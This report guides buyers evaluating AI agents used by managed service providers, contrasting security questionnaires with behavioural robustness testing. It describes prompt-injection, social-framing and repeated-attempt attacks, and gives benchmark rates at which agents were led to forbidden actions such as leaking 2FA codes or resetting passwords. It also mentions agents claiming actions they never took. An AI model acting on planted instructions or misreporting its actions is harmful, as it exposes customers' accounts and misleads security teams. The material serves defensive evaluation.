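# Vendor due diligence for AI agents in managed services: questions that reveal robustness beyond benchmark scores

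## AI agents in managed services and who answers for them

A managed service provider (MSP) is a company that runs IT or security for other organisations under a continuing contract. Its staff install updates, look after servers, watch networks for intruders and help employees who cannot log in. The UK government's *Relevant managed service providers* (2025), a policy paper about a bill to regulate such companies, defines a managed service as the ongoing management of a customer's IT systems by a provider that connects to those systems or gets access to them some other way. The definition covers help desks and security monitoring, but not advice given by email or the one-off installation of a system.

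MSPs now hand some of this work to AI agents. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act as well as reply, so software that resets a password is an agent, but a chatbot that only explains how to reset it is not. On a service desk, agents answer routine questions, reset credentials and route tickets (the records of each request) to the right team. In security work, they triage alerts, separating those that need a person from those that don't. Some also make remote changes, such as installing a patch. ITSM.tools' *The MSP Agentic AI Execution Gap in Service Delivery* names password resets, account unlocks and ticket triage among the obvious places to start. KPMG (2026), which sells managed services itself, lists cybersecurity, IT diagnostics and coding, and regulatory reporting.

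It is hard to say how many MSPs have gone this far. The most specific polling, summarised by ITSM.tools, was done by the research firm Omdia and paid for by SuperOps, which sells IT management software to MSPs. Even so, Omdia placed most organisations at an early stage in which the AI recommends and a person acts, which is not the result a seller of automation would prefer. Those polls date from mid-to-late 2025, so adoption has probably changed since. Mitchell (2026), in *AI use widespread among IT service providers, GTIA finds*, reports a newer but vaguer figure from the trade association GTIA. It found that 97% of IT service providers use some form of AI internally, but that would include a technician who drafts emails with a chatbot.

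### One password reset, step by step

Take a payroll clerk at one of an MSP's customers who has forgotten her password and writes to the service desk's chat window. Products differ, but an agent with the power to reset passwords would typically handle her request like this:

1. The harness receives her message. The harness is the software around the model: its instructions, memory, tools, filters and permission checks. It notes which tenant the message came from (a tenant is one customer's separate data and systems within a service that many customers share) and whether the sender has signed in. The clerk hasn't, because she can't.
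2. The harness assembles a text for the model. This holds the general instructions for the agent, the MSP's rules for this tenant, a list of available tools, perhaps some old tickets and help articles, and the clerk's message. The model receives all of it as one long run of text.
3. The model produces an output. This may be a reply, such as a request for her employee number, or it may be a tool call, a structured request that makes software carry out an action. Here the tool call would contain the name of the reset tool and the account to change.
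4. The harness checks the tool call. A careful harness confirms that the account belongs to the right tenant and that a separate identity check has succeeded, and it might hold the request for human approval if the account is an administrator's. A careless one passes the call straight on.
5. The tool contacts the customer's directory, the system that stores its user accounts, and presents a credential that somebody gave the agent for this purpose. The directory changes the password. It has no access to the conversation. All it receives is a valid order from an account with the right to give it.
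6. The result goes back to the model, which writes a reply to the clerk, and the harness closes the ticket.

A good system also keeps a trace, the time-ordered record of what the agent received, which tools it called and what changed. Without one, it is hard to tell a real reset from an ungrounded action claim, in which an agent says it did something but made no matching tool call. The clerk would soon notice that the reset hadn't happened, but a security team that reads "account disabled" in a closed ticket might not realize the account is still active.

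Password resets are awkward to automate because the person asking has lost the usual proof of who they are. Security therefore depends heavily on where the identity check sits, which may not be visible from the chat window. If the check is only an instruction in step 2 ("verify the user first"), anyone who talks the model out of it gets the reset. An attacker would also have to beat the code if step 4 refused every reset that lacked a confirmation from the identity system.

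### How attackers fool an agent

Social framing means using a false identity, authority, emergency or relationship to make a forbidden request look legitimate. For example, a stranger might contact a service desk posing as a finance director who has a board meeting in a few minutes.

Prompt injection is text that an agent reads as data but treats as an instruction. It is indirect when it arrives in a ticket, email, document or web page. For example, an attacker might submit an ordinary fault report with a log file that contains a hidden command to grant someone extra access. The weakness arises in step 2 of the reset, where the model receives instructions and outside material in the same stream. ITPro's *The MSP trust problem*, an opinion piece by Glen Williams, head of the security provider Cyberfort, notes that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned about it.

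A multi-turn attack develops over several messages or attempts. The attacker might first ask how resets work, then get a contact detail changed, and finally ask for the reset, which now goes to the attacker's phone. Many such attackers are adaptive, meaning they change each attempt based on the agent's last answer.

The attack success rate is the share of attack trials that reach a defined forbidden outcome. If a tester makes 200 attempts to get a reset without an identity check and 6 of them work, the rate is 3%. The rate depends on which outcomes the tester defines as forbidden. A tester who counts only completed resets will miss cases where the agent tells a stranger the name of an employee's manager, even if the help desk accepts that name as proof of identity.

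### Who buys from whom, and who can see what

In the simplest arrangement, four parties are involved in giving the clerk her new password. Her employer buys IT support from the MSP, which buys the agent from a vendor. The vendor usually builds the agent on a model from a separate model provider and pays for each use. The buyer is whoever has to judge the agent, which may be the MSP choosing a product or the customer choosing an MSP that uses one. The MSP and the customer can see different things about the agent because they are at different places in the chain.

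| Party | Buys from | Can usually see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | MSP | Its own tickets, and changes in its own directory | The agent's instructions, or the model's inputs |
| MSP | Agent vendor | Tickets and agent actions across all its tenants, and any logs the product offers | The vendor's code, or the raw traffic to the model |
| Agent vendor | Model provider | The harness, and the traces it keeps | How the provider trained the model, or anything in the customer's systems that no tool returns |
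| Model provider | Suppliers of computing power | The text that goes into and comes out of the model, for as long as it keeps it | Whether the clerk was really the clerk, or what the tool changed |

Arrangements vary. An MSP may build its own agent. A vendor may run an open model on its own servers, in which case no outside model provider receives the text. A customer may buy the agent itself and ask the MSP to manage it, as ITPro's *The managed service category nobody's named. Yet* recommends. Tricia Carroll of the software company monday.com, who wrote that piece, has an interest in MSPs taking on this work, but the gap she describes is real enough. When a person misroutes a ticket, it is clear whose manager to call, but when an agent does it, the fault could lie with the customer's rules, the MSP's configuration, the vendor's harness or the model, and no single party holds all the evidence.

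Each company in this chain has contracts only with the companies directly next to it. A customer that wants to know whether the model changed last month has no contract with the model provider, so its question passes through two other companies, often in a security questionnaire, and the answer comes back the same way. Some of the chain does appear in the contracts. Cognizant, a large IT services company, has a template agreement for UK public-sector clients that includes a liability limit, data processing terms and a schedule of third-party subprocessors, the other firms that handle personal data on its behalf. A schedule like that may show a customer that another company receives its data, but it won't show how that company's product behaves when someone tries to deceive it.

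Regulation covers only part of the chain. The UK bill would require medium and large MSPs to manage security risks and report significant incidents to a regulator, though ITPro described it in late 2026 as still going through Parliament. According to the UK government paper, selling software as a product does not in itself count as providing a managed service. An agent vendor that sells only software would therefore seem not to be providing one, though the paper doesn't discuss AI. In the EU, Williams notes, financial firms that use an outside IT provider remain responsible themselves under the Digital Operational Resilience Act.

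### Why one fooled agent can affect many tenants

An MSP's access makes it worth attacking. The UK government paper describes the effect of such an attack as a "one to many" impact and gives two examples. In Operation Cloud Hopper, attackers broke into several MSPs and used them to reach the intellectual property and sensitive data of customers around the world. In May 2024, an incident involving an MSP let hackers into the UK Ministry of Defence's payroll network and put the personal data of around 270,000 serving personnel, reservists and veterans at risk. The tools MSPs use carry the same danger. Williams writes that in February 2026 the security firm Huntress saw attackers exploit a flaw in BeyondTrust Remote Support, a product for controlling computers remotely, in at least ten organisations.

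These cases show that whoever gets hold of an MSP's access can reach its customers, although none of them involved a fooled AI agent. An agent inherits some of that access, and how much depends on the setup. If the MSP gives the agent one powerful credential for all tenants, a successful injection in one customer's ticket could lead to a change in another customer's systems. An attack can also spread more slowly through a shared memory or library of help articles, because text that an attacker plants through one tenant can later appear in the agent's work for the others.

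Separate credentials and separate memory for each tenant close off both routes, and a buyer should want them. But the same model and much the same harness still serve every tenant, so a trick that works on the agent at one company has a good chance of working at the next. Human help desks vary more, so a trick that fools one worker may fail on another.

### Clorox v. Cognizant

The best-documented precedent is a lawsuit that does not involve AI. In July 2025 Clorox, the American maker of bleach and other household goods, sued Cognizant in the Superior Court of California over a 2023 cyberattack. Cognizant had run Clorox's employee service desk since 2013. The following account of the calls is Clorox's, and no court has made findings on it.

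On 11 August 2023, according to The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack*, someone posing as an employee called the help desk and asked for a new password for Okta, a login service. The worker asked the caller to connect to Clorox's private network first. The caller had no password for that either, and the worker reset both. The caller then reported trouble with Microsoft multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity after the password, and the worker reset that too. Later the same day, the caller got the Microsoft factor reset again in a second call and the Okta credentials reset again in a third. The help desk also changed the phone number to which the employee's login codes were texted.

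Clorox alleges that the attacker used this access to explore the network and identify a second employee, who worked in IT security. In two more calls, the attacker obtained resets for that employee's account, which had privileged access.

Clorox did have rules against this. Under its January 2023 procedure, desk workers had to send callers to a verification and self-reset tool or, if the tool was down, ask for the caller's username and the name of their manager. They also had to email the employee and the manager after a reset. Clorox claims that the worker took none of these steps. Carrier Management (2025), carrying a Reuters report, describes three partial transcripts in the lawsuit that allegedly show support staff resetting passwords without checking who was calling. (The fallback check would not have been much of an obstacle in any case, since an attacker can often find a manager's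 name on LinkedIn.)

Clorox says it noticed the intruder after three hours and had to take its systems offline, pause manufacturing and process orders by hand. It claims $380 million in damages from Cognizant, plus punitive damages, but Cognizant disputes that it should pay. Clorox also reports $49 million in repair costs and $100 million in insurance recoveries.

Cognizant's defence is mostly about the scope of its work. Its spokesman Jeff DeMarrais told CRN (*Clorox Sues Cognizant For Allegedly Providing Network Credentials Without Authentication*) that Clorox had hired the company for "a narrow scope of help desk services", which it had reasonably performed, and that "Cognizant did not manage cybersecurity for Clorox." He blamed the damage on Clorox's "inept" security. He did not address the individual calls in that statement.

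TechRadar's *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach* lists four claims in the suit: breach of contract, breach of the duty of good faith and fair dealing, gross negligence, and intentional misrepresentation. In March 2026, a California judge dismissed the misrepresentation claim but let most of the suit proceed, according to *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026). The other three claims survive if the judge dismissed nothing else. Letting a claim proceed does not establish that it is true, and press coverage up to early October 2026 shows no later ruling.

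By Clorox's account, the attacker needed no technical skill, only social framing spread over several calls, and succeeded because the identity check was a written rule that the worker could skip. An AI agent doing the same job has the same weakness if its identity check exists only in its instructions. If the harness also keeps no memory between conversations, the agent can't tell the third reset request of the day for the same account from the first.

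The argument about scope would also apply to AI agents. An agent vendor could say that it sold a tool for handling tickets and never agreed to verify anyone's identity, and an MSP could point to the vendor. A buyer would have to read the contracts to find out which of them will pay, and even those may not settle it. Cognizant's *Form 10Q Q1 2026* (2026), a quarterly report to its investors, warns that the liability limits in its client contracts may not be enforceable in all instances. The same filing reports that in April 2026, a month after the ruling, Cognizant agreed to pay about $600 million for Astreya, which it describes as an "AI-first" provider of managed IT services.

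## What standard security questionnaires ask and what they miss

Before an MSP buys an agent, or a customer hires an MSP that runs one, the buyer usually sends the seller a security questionnaire, a long list of questions about how the seller protects its systems and its customers' data. Some buyers write their own, but many send a standard form that an industry body maintains. The main forms now include questions about AI, and a buyer should still send one. The answers will show whether the vendor claims to have the usual safeguards, but rarely how often someone can get the agent to bypass them with prompts.

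### How a vendor questionnaire works

The buyer chooses a questionnaire, removes whatever doesn't apply and sends it as a spreadsheet or web form. It usually goes to the vendor's compliance or sales team, who pass the harder questions to engineers. According to EDUCAUSE's *HECVAT FAQs for Corporations*, a help page from an association for technology in higher education, several people may handle the form before every answer is accurate. Most questions are yes-or-no, with room for a comment. The vendor attaches its security policies, perhaps a summary of a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in), and any audit reports. The buyer reviews the answers and documents, sends follow-up questions and gives the vendor a risk rating.

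ServiceNow, which sells software for managing suppliers, warns in *Using the SIG questionnaire for a risk assessment* that buyers have to work out for themselves which answers are right. Any reviewer knows that "no" is a bad answer to "Do you encrypt backups?", but fewer can judge an answer like "we apply prompt hardening".

Vendors can now get some of their answers from templates or software. Wolfia's *Do you log AI interactions for audit purposes?* offers a ready-made answer to the question in its title for vendors to adapt. Aguardic sells a tool that finds the AI questions in an uploaded questionnaire and drafts answers in Word, with citations to laws and standards. The company says these drafts describe controls that go live once the vendor has set up its workspace, so a buyer could conceivably receive the answer before the control exists. Buyers are automating too. In August 2026 EDUCAUSE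 scheduled a training session on using generative AI to analyse vendors' responses and write follow-up questions. None of this is dishonest, and vendors have always reused old answers, but a fluent paragraph about AI logging is weak evidence that anyone at the vendor has looked at the logs.

### SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates

Vendors fill in these forms themselves, so buyers also ask for third-party evidence. The two most common documents are a SOC 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate.

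In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant assesses a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The report always covers security, and the vendor decides whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. In a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the controls were suitably designed on one date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also judges whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months, and lists the tests and any exceptions. For example, the auditor might pick 25 new staff accounts and check that a manager approved each one.

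ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, including how a company assesses risks, assigns responsibility and reviews its own work. A certification body audits the company and issues a certificate that normally lasts three years, with lighter audits in between. The certificate is short, and a buyer learns more from its scope and from the statement of applicability, which lists the controls the company has adopted.

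ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the same approach to AI. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes it as a management system standard that sets requirements and high-level control objectives for AI governance. A certified vendor has satisfied an auditor that it has a process for finding and handling AI risks. The standard does not set a minimum performance level for the agent itself, so two certified vendors could sell agents that differ greatly in how easily they are fooled.

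Scope is a problem with all three. A vendor may have obtained its SOC 2 report for a ticketing platform and added the agent a year later. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) direct auditors to get the SOC 2 or ISO 27001 report and "Check if AI-specific risks were part of the scope." A buyer can do most of this in half an hour by looking for the agent in the system description, comparing the audit period with the agent's launch date, and checking whether the auditor examined the model provider or excluded it as another party's responsibility.

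### The SIG and the CAIQ

The Standardized Information Gathering questionnaire (SIG) comes from Shared Assessments, a membership organisation for people who manage supplier risk. Its *SIG EV Questionnaire* lists 21 risk domains, including access control, physical security, the vendor's own suppliers and now artificial intelligence. A one-year corporate licence costs $7,000. Buyers rarely send all of it. Rescana's *SIG Questionnaire* describes SIG Core as several hundred questions for vendors that handle sensitive data, and SIG Lite as a much shorter screen.

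Published counts of the SIG's questions vary. ComplyDog's *What is a SIG questionnaire* found counts of 825 and 855 for Core, and 126, 128 and 150 for Lite, with both versions drawn from a library that Shared Assessments puts at 1,855 questions. ComplyDog attributes some of the variation to the SIG changing every year while old figures stay online. A buyer can get the exact number by counting the rows in the workbook it is sending.

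Shared Assessments supplies the SIG's questions with the licence, but its public pages indicate what the AI domain is for. The SIG maps to ISO 42001 and to the AI risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute. *Coming Soon*, Shared Assessments' announcement of the 2026 edition, presents the ISO 42001 material as a way to assess suppliers' AI practices for "fairness, transparency, and accountability". Those are reasonable things to ask about, but they're not closely related to whether a stranger could get the payroll clerk's password from an agent. Anyone with a licence should check whether the domain has any questions about an agent under attack.

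The Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (CAIQ) is a free alternative from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that sets security guidance for cloud services. Its questions follow the alliance's Cloud Controls Matrix, a catalogue of safeguards a cloud provider should have. Vendors can publish their completed forms in a public registry called STAR, so a buyer can sometimes read the answers before contacting the vendor.

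### The new AI questions

The Cloud Security Alliance extended its security questionnaire to AI in 2025 and updated the AI version on 23 June 2026. The *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) has a section where vendors justify their answers and give evidence, so they do more than tick boxes. The questions are still of a familiar type, such as the alliance's own example, "Are audit policies reviewed annually?"

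Bregkou reports that the new version has 320 questions by the alliance's count. The questions are based on the AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of 247 control objectives in 18 domains. Thirteen of the objectives concern the security of the model. Some articles give 243 objectives, the number in the previous version. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) adds that the matrix divides responsibility among roles, including model providers, application providers and AI customers. This suits the chain of companies behind an MSP's agent. An agent vendor would usually count as an application provider, and the buyer can also ask it for the model provider's answers.

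A vendor that files the AI-CAIQ in the registry gets "STAR for AI Level 1", which is a self-assessment. Level 2 requires a third-party audit. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Hub* (2025) lists a Level 1 entry from OneShield, whose platform handles insurance policies and claims. OneShield filed the questionnaire's earlier version 1.0.2 for its AI product in November 2025. A buyer should first check an entry's questionnaire version and date, because the vendor may have changed the model since filing.

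Colleges have their own form, the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit (HECVAT). SaltyCloud's *HECVAT 4.0* counts 321 questions in the current edition, of which 32 concern AI. Vendors answer those 32 only if they report that their product uses AI or will within 12 months. A vendor that answers "no" has to describe what it does instead. The University of Massachusetts system requires a HECVAT from every supplier of AI products, so an MSP that sells an agent there would have to complete one. According to EDUCAUSE's *Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit*, the form is free to colleges and their vendors, but anyone else, including an MSP with no university customers, needs permission to use it.

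The table lists the items in these documents that bear most directly on whether an attacker can fool an agent. Entries beginning with AIS are controls from the matrix, which the AI-CAIQ turns into questions. The HECVAT entry follows the paraphrase in HECVAT Pro's *AI Feature Audit Logging Requirements*, and the last comes from ProcessUnity, a supplier-risk platform that planned to add eight AI controls in March 2026.

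| Subject | Item | An answer that would satisfy it | What the buyer still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security testing | AIS-05: "Implement a testing strategy" | A test plan that covers prompt injection, with results and fixes on file | How many attacks the vendor tried and how many worked |
| Hostile input | AIS-09: "Validate, filter, modify or block" it | An input filter and regular red-team exercises, in which testers play the attacker | How often an attack gets past the filter |
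| Planted instructions | AIS-15: help the model "clearly distinguish" instructions from data | A description of how the harness marks outside text | Whether the model obeys outside text anyway |
| Agent limits | AIS-11: "Establish security boundaries for agents" | A list of permitted tools and actions, with technical enforcement | What an attacker can get the agent to do inside those limits |
| Logging | HECVAT AISC-03: record the user, date and action | A sample log with those fields | Whether the log shows what happened next |
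| Model changes | "Is there a process in place to log all AI model versions" | A version history | Whether the vendor repeated its attack tests after each change |

AIS-15 shows the difficulty best. To meet it, a vendor might put markers around outside text so that the model can tell it from instructions. An auditor can confirm that the markers are there, but the model may still follow an instruction between them, and only testing can show how often it does.

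The alliance's auditing guidelines go well beyond yes-or-no answers. For AIS-09, auditors confirm that red teaming takes place, read the reports and check that the findings led to improvements. For AIS-11, they inspect logs for unapproved tool calls. An auditor who does this properly may see the figures a buyer wants. However, the guidelines for these two controls set no minimum number of trials and no maximum failure rate, so an auditor could pass a fragile agent as well as a robust one.

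The matrix also has a control on security metrics, AIS-03, whose guidelines suggest the prompt rejection rate as one metric. This rate measures behaviour, but it can mislead because it counts only the attacks that the filter caught. A vendor whose filter misses most attacks could report the same rate as one whose filter misses none, if the second vendor faced fewer attackers.

Vendors may offer an AIUC-1 certificate instead. AIUC-1 is a security and reliability standard for AI agents. Bregkou compared it with the matrix and found no counterpart for 104 of the matrix's 247 controls. She works for the alliance, so she has some interest in a result that favors its matrix. AIUC-1's designers deliberately left 97 of the 104 controls, including physical security and business continuity, to SOC 2 and ISO 27001. The other seven are specific to AI, and in the second-quarter 2026 version they included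 AIS-15 and testing AI incident plans. A buyer who accepts AIUC-1 should therefore still ask for a SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate.

### Control questions and behavioural questions

Nearly all the questions in the table are control questions, which ask whether a safeguard exists. Behavioural questions ask how often the agent fails, under which attack, in which configuration and on which date.

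The Clorox case shows why the difference matters. If anyone had asked in the summer of 2023 whether the help desk had a written procedure for verifying callers, the honest answer would have been yes. To learn in advance whether workers followed it, someone would have had to make test calls under a false name and count how many ended in a new password.

A Type 2 SOC 2 report is better evidence than a policy document because the auditor takes a sample and counts exceptions. But the sample comes from ordinary operations, in which almost everyone who asks for a reset is a real employee. An agent could handle every one of those requests correctly and still grant a reset to the first person who lies to it skillfully.

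For much of conventional security, there is little difference between asking whether a control exists and asking whether it withstands attack. If a vendor has encrypted its disks properly, a thief can't read them without the key. But a language model that refuses one request may comply when the attacker rewords it. A buyer who is told "we instruct the agent to verify identity" therefore learns little about how the agent will handle the next request.

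For the same reason, some control questions about agents are very useful. One example is whether the harness itself enforces the identity check. The harness is ordinary software, so a yes, if true, is more useful than a long report on how the model declined requests. A buyer should ask where each safeguard is implemented before deciding how much measurement it needs.

### The prompt injection question, asked both ways

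Take the most obvious question a buyer could put to an agent vendor: "Do you test for prompt injection?"

A typical answer might be, "Yes. We run adversarial tests before each major release as part of our secure development process." This would largely satisfy AIS-05. A vendor could truthfully give the same answer if an engineer had pasted 20 well-known attacks into the chat window, with the tools disconnected, and seen none of them work. Twenty failed attacks don't rule out much. If each attack had the same independent chance of succeeding, that chance could be as high as 14% and all 20 would still fail about one time in twenty. The test also missed the most important attack route for a service desk, which is text inside a ticket.

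The behavioural version is a request for a short record:

- the version of the agent and its model, and which tools were on during the test
- where the testers planted the instructions, such as ticket text, attachments or email
- the number of trials, and the attack budget (how many attempts and how much effort each attacker got)
- which outcomes counted as failures, and how many trials ended in each
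- what the vendor fixed, and what happened when it ran the test again, with dates for both runs

Here is an invented example of a strong reply. In August 2026 the vendor tested the version now on sale, with the password-reset and ticket-editing tools switched on. It planted instructions in tickets and attachments and ran 400 trials, each allowing up to ten attempts by testers who could adapt their approach. In 14 trials the model issued an improper reset request. The harness blocked nine of these, and the other five changed passwords. The vendor then moved the identity check from the model's instructions to the harness. In September it ran another 400 trials, in which the model issued 12 improper reset requests and no passwords changed.

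In the vendor's reply, the attack success rate for a completed reset fell from 1.25% to zero in 400 trials, which on the same assumption as before leaves room for a true rate of up to about 0.7%. The model was about as easy to fool in September as in August, so the improvement came from the harness. The buyer's next concern is therefore any tool that doesn't have a similar check behind it. The buyer can also verify the reply, because a vendor that ran 400 trials should be able to show the traces of the five that changed a password, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary.

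Some vendors will refuse to answer because the details would help attackers. That is a good reason to withhold the wording of an attack that still works, but not the number of trials or the date.

Standard forms handle this pair of answers badly because a yes/no question gives both vendors the same score. A reviewer who reads the comments may even rate the second vendor lower, because it admitted to changing five passwords for an attacker while the first admitted no failures. If buyers mark vendors down for failures the vendors found, fixed and disclosed, vendors will soon stop disclosing them. It makes more sense to mark vendors down for leaving out the number.

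### What to keep from the standard forms

The forms are still worth using. They let a buyer compare ten vendors on the same questions, which Shared Assessments' *SIG Excel Questionnaire* lists as one of the product's main uses. They also save small vendors a lot of work. A company with six employees can complete the AI-CAIQ once and send it to every prospect, whereas answering separate questionnaires from thirty buyers could keep one employee busy all year. Behavioural testing is more expensive, and a buyer who demanded 400 trials from every vendor would favour large ones.

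The forms also cover things that attack tests don't. An agent that never falls for a false identity is still a bad purchase if the vendor keeps every customer's tickets indefinitely on a server that all its contractors can read. The buyer should keep the questions on hosting, encryption, staff access, data retention and deletion, subcontractors and backups, because most have stable answers that an auditor can check. Some of the new AI items belong in the same group. HECVAT has a question on whether a customer can switch off the AI features (AIGN-02 in HECVAT Pro), which an MSP will want to do during an incident. GovRAMP, which reviews the security of cloud products for American state and local governments, suggests asking which model the product uses and whether the vendor built it or bought it. GovRAMP also warns in its guide that the questions don't guarantee security.

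Vendors can lie in a self-attestation, but this is probably the smaller problem, because a false written statement is risky for a company that hopes to keep the customer. More often, someone probably answers in good faith about a different version of the product, or a compliance officer copies last year's answer without asking an engineer. An auditor helps with both problems, but neither the auditor nor the vendor can make up for a form with no question about failure rates.

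A buyer should follow up when a vendor answers yes to a question about testing, agent limits or logging. HECVAT Pro notes that many companies log requests to their AI features but forget to log the outcomes. Such a company could answer yes to AISC-03 and still not know whether an agent had reset an account, so the buyer should ask for one complete trace.

Better questionnaires may come. Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the alliance is preparing an annex to its AI work, with validation protocols due between October and December 2026, pilot assessments in the first half of 2027, and registry entries and benchmarking in the second half. The alliance had not published the text of the annex's controls when the article appeared in May 2026, so it is too early to tell whether they will require measured failure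 rates. A buyer choosing an agent this year can send the AI-CAIQ or the SIG and attach a page of behavioural questions only about the actions that would do the most harm. For a service desk, good first topics would be password resets and changes to login phone numbers.

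## What a benchmark score says about a deployed agent

A vendor may answer a whole page of behavioural questions with one number, such as "our agent blocks 99% of attacks". This is at least a claim about behaviour, equivalent to an attack success rate of 1%. But very different tests can produce the same figure, so a buyer who doesn't know which test the vendor ran can't tell whether the agent is robust.

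Suppose vendor A collects 10,000 attack messages from public websites and sends each one to its agent once, and 100 work. Vendor B builds 100 service-desk scenarios and pays skilled testers to make up to 100 attempts at each, changing their approach after each failure. They succeed in one scenario. Both vendors can advertise a 99% score, but vendor B's agent withstood at least 9,900 attempts by testers who were adapting to it, while anyone who copies vendor A's list can expect to beat vendor A's agent within a few hundred messages.

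### One model, three scores

The same thing happens with real models. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's instructions, and 3.77% of indirect attacks in the company's August 2026 tests. Gray Swan, which tests AI systems by attacking them, has a benchmark for indirect attacks called IPI. Attackers given up to 15 attempts beat the same model 20.0% of the time on it, according to figures quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). A vendor that builds on this model could therefore claim to block 99.95%, 96% or 80% of attacks and cite a source for each figure.

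The 0.05% is probably the most flattering of the three. OpenAI trained the automated attacker used in that test because its latest models had "saturated" the common robustness tests (OpenAI, *GPT-Red*, 2026). It also uses this attacker to make its models more robust, and a model will usually do better against an attacker that its developer has used to improve it. The gap between direct and indirect attacks persists in a later model, GPT-6 Sol. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's figure for direct attacks on that model as 99.99%.

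The indirect figure is especially important for a service desk because strangers can often get text into a ticket. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the largest public comparison of the two routes, a competition that Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 simulated jobs, each with tools, rules and a defined forbidden outcome. They didn't know which model they faced, but they got immediate feedback on each attempt and competed for $171,800 in prizes. Direct attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time and indirect ones 27.1%. For forbidden actions, the category closest to an improper password reset, the rates were 4.2% for direct attacks and 36.8% for indirect ones.

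Those models are old, so their rates are not a reliable guide to current products. The competition still shows how much the result depends on how testers count. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times, or about 3.4%. The paper's rates are based on user sessions instead of single attempts, and its overall rate is 12.7%. Participants eventually got every model to commit every type of violation they tried, so the rate by behaviour is 100%.

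### What counts as success, and who decides

An average over many forbidden outcomes can hide the one a buyer cares about. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* shows this with tests on an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the upgraded October 2024 version). The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then called the US AI Safety Institute, published it in January 2025. The testers used AgentDojo, a public test suite from ETH Zurich with simulated office, travel, Slack and banking environments. In each scenario, the agent worked on an ordinary task and came across data that contained a planted instruction. The attack succeeded if the agent carried out that instruction.

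The average success rate across five planted tasks was 57%, but some tasks succeeded far more often and others far less. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's largest files and demanding a ransom. One was to send a two-factor authentication code to a stranger, which would be a serious security failure on a service desk. Running a malicious script was dangerous and often succeeded. The data theft succeeded less often but could do more harm than any number of harmless emails. An MSP should therefore ask for separate rates for password resets, changes to login phone numbers and any other action that could do serious harm.

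A test also needs a way to decide whether each attack attempt worked. In the Gray Swan competition, an AI judge ruled first, and human experts handled appeals. Appeals can correct the judge when it misses a real success, but no attacker appeals a win awarded by mistake. The researchers applied a stricter AI judge before turning the winning attacks into a benchmark. A vendor's own test may have no appeals process. But a password reset needs little judging, because the tester can check the directory to see whether the password changed.

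### Honest requests that the agent refuses

An agent that refuses every request blocks 100% of attacks, so a vendor that reports a block rate should also report how many legitimate requests the agent refused in the same configuration.

Even a small rate of false alarms matters because honest requests far outnumber hostile ones. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 tickets a month, ten of them hostile. A filter that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly stops 2% of honest tickets will stop about ten attacks and 200 honest tickets. About 95% of the stopped tickets will be honest, so the technicians who review them will be tempted to approve everything without checking.

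Developers also struggle with this. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, although Anthropic considers the new model's safeguards equally robust. These blocks concern risky cybersecurity and biology requests, a different problem from prompt injection. If Anthropic is right, many of the earlier blocks were unnecessary.

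### Repeated attempts

A real attacker can usually try again. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, the chance that k of them all fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1% and k = 50, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. It rises to 63% with 100 attempts and 95% with 300. To keep it below 5% over 50 attempts, a vendor would have to reduce p to about 0.1%, a tenth of the rate for an agent that "blocks 99% of attacks."

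An attacker can also get 50 attempts by sending one hostile ticket to each of 50 tenants of the same MSP, and no tenant sees more than one. But the harness can limit k. If it freezes an account's reset function after three failed identity checks, the same 1% chance per attempt gives the attacker only about a 3% chance per account.

Some developers now publish results by number of attempts in their system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives these figures for Anthropic's Opus 4.5, and the technology news site VentureBeat gives them for its successor, Opus 4.6. The table compares these and other measured rates with the formula's predictions.

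| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Formula's prediction | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded), five planted tasks | 57% | 80% within 25 | Almost 100% | CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.5, a Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10; 63% within 100 | 38%; 99% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Almost 100% | VentureBeat |
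| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan's IPI benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan's IPI benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% | Schneier on Security |

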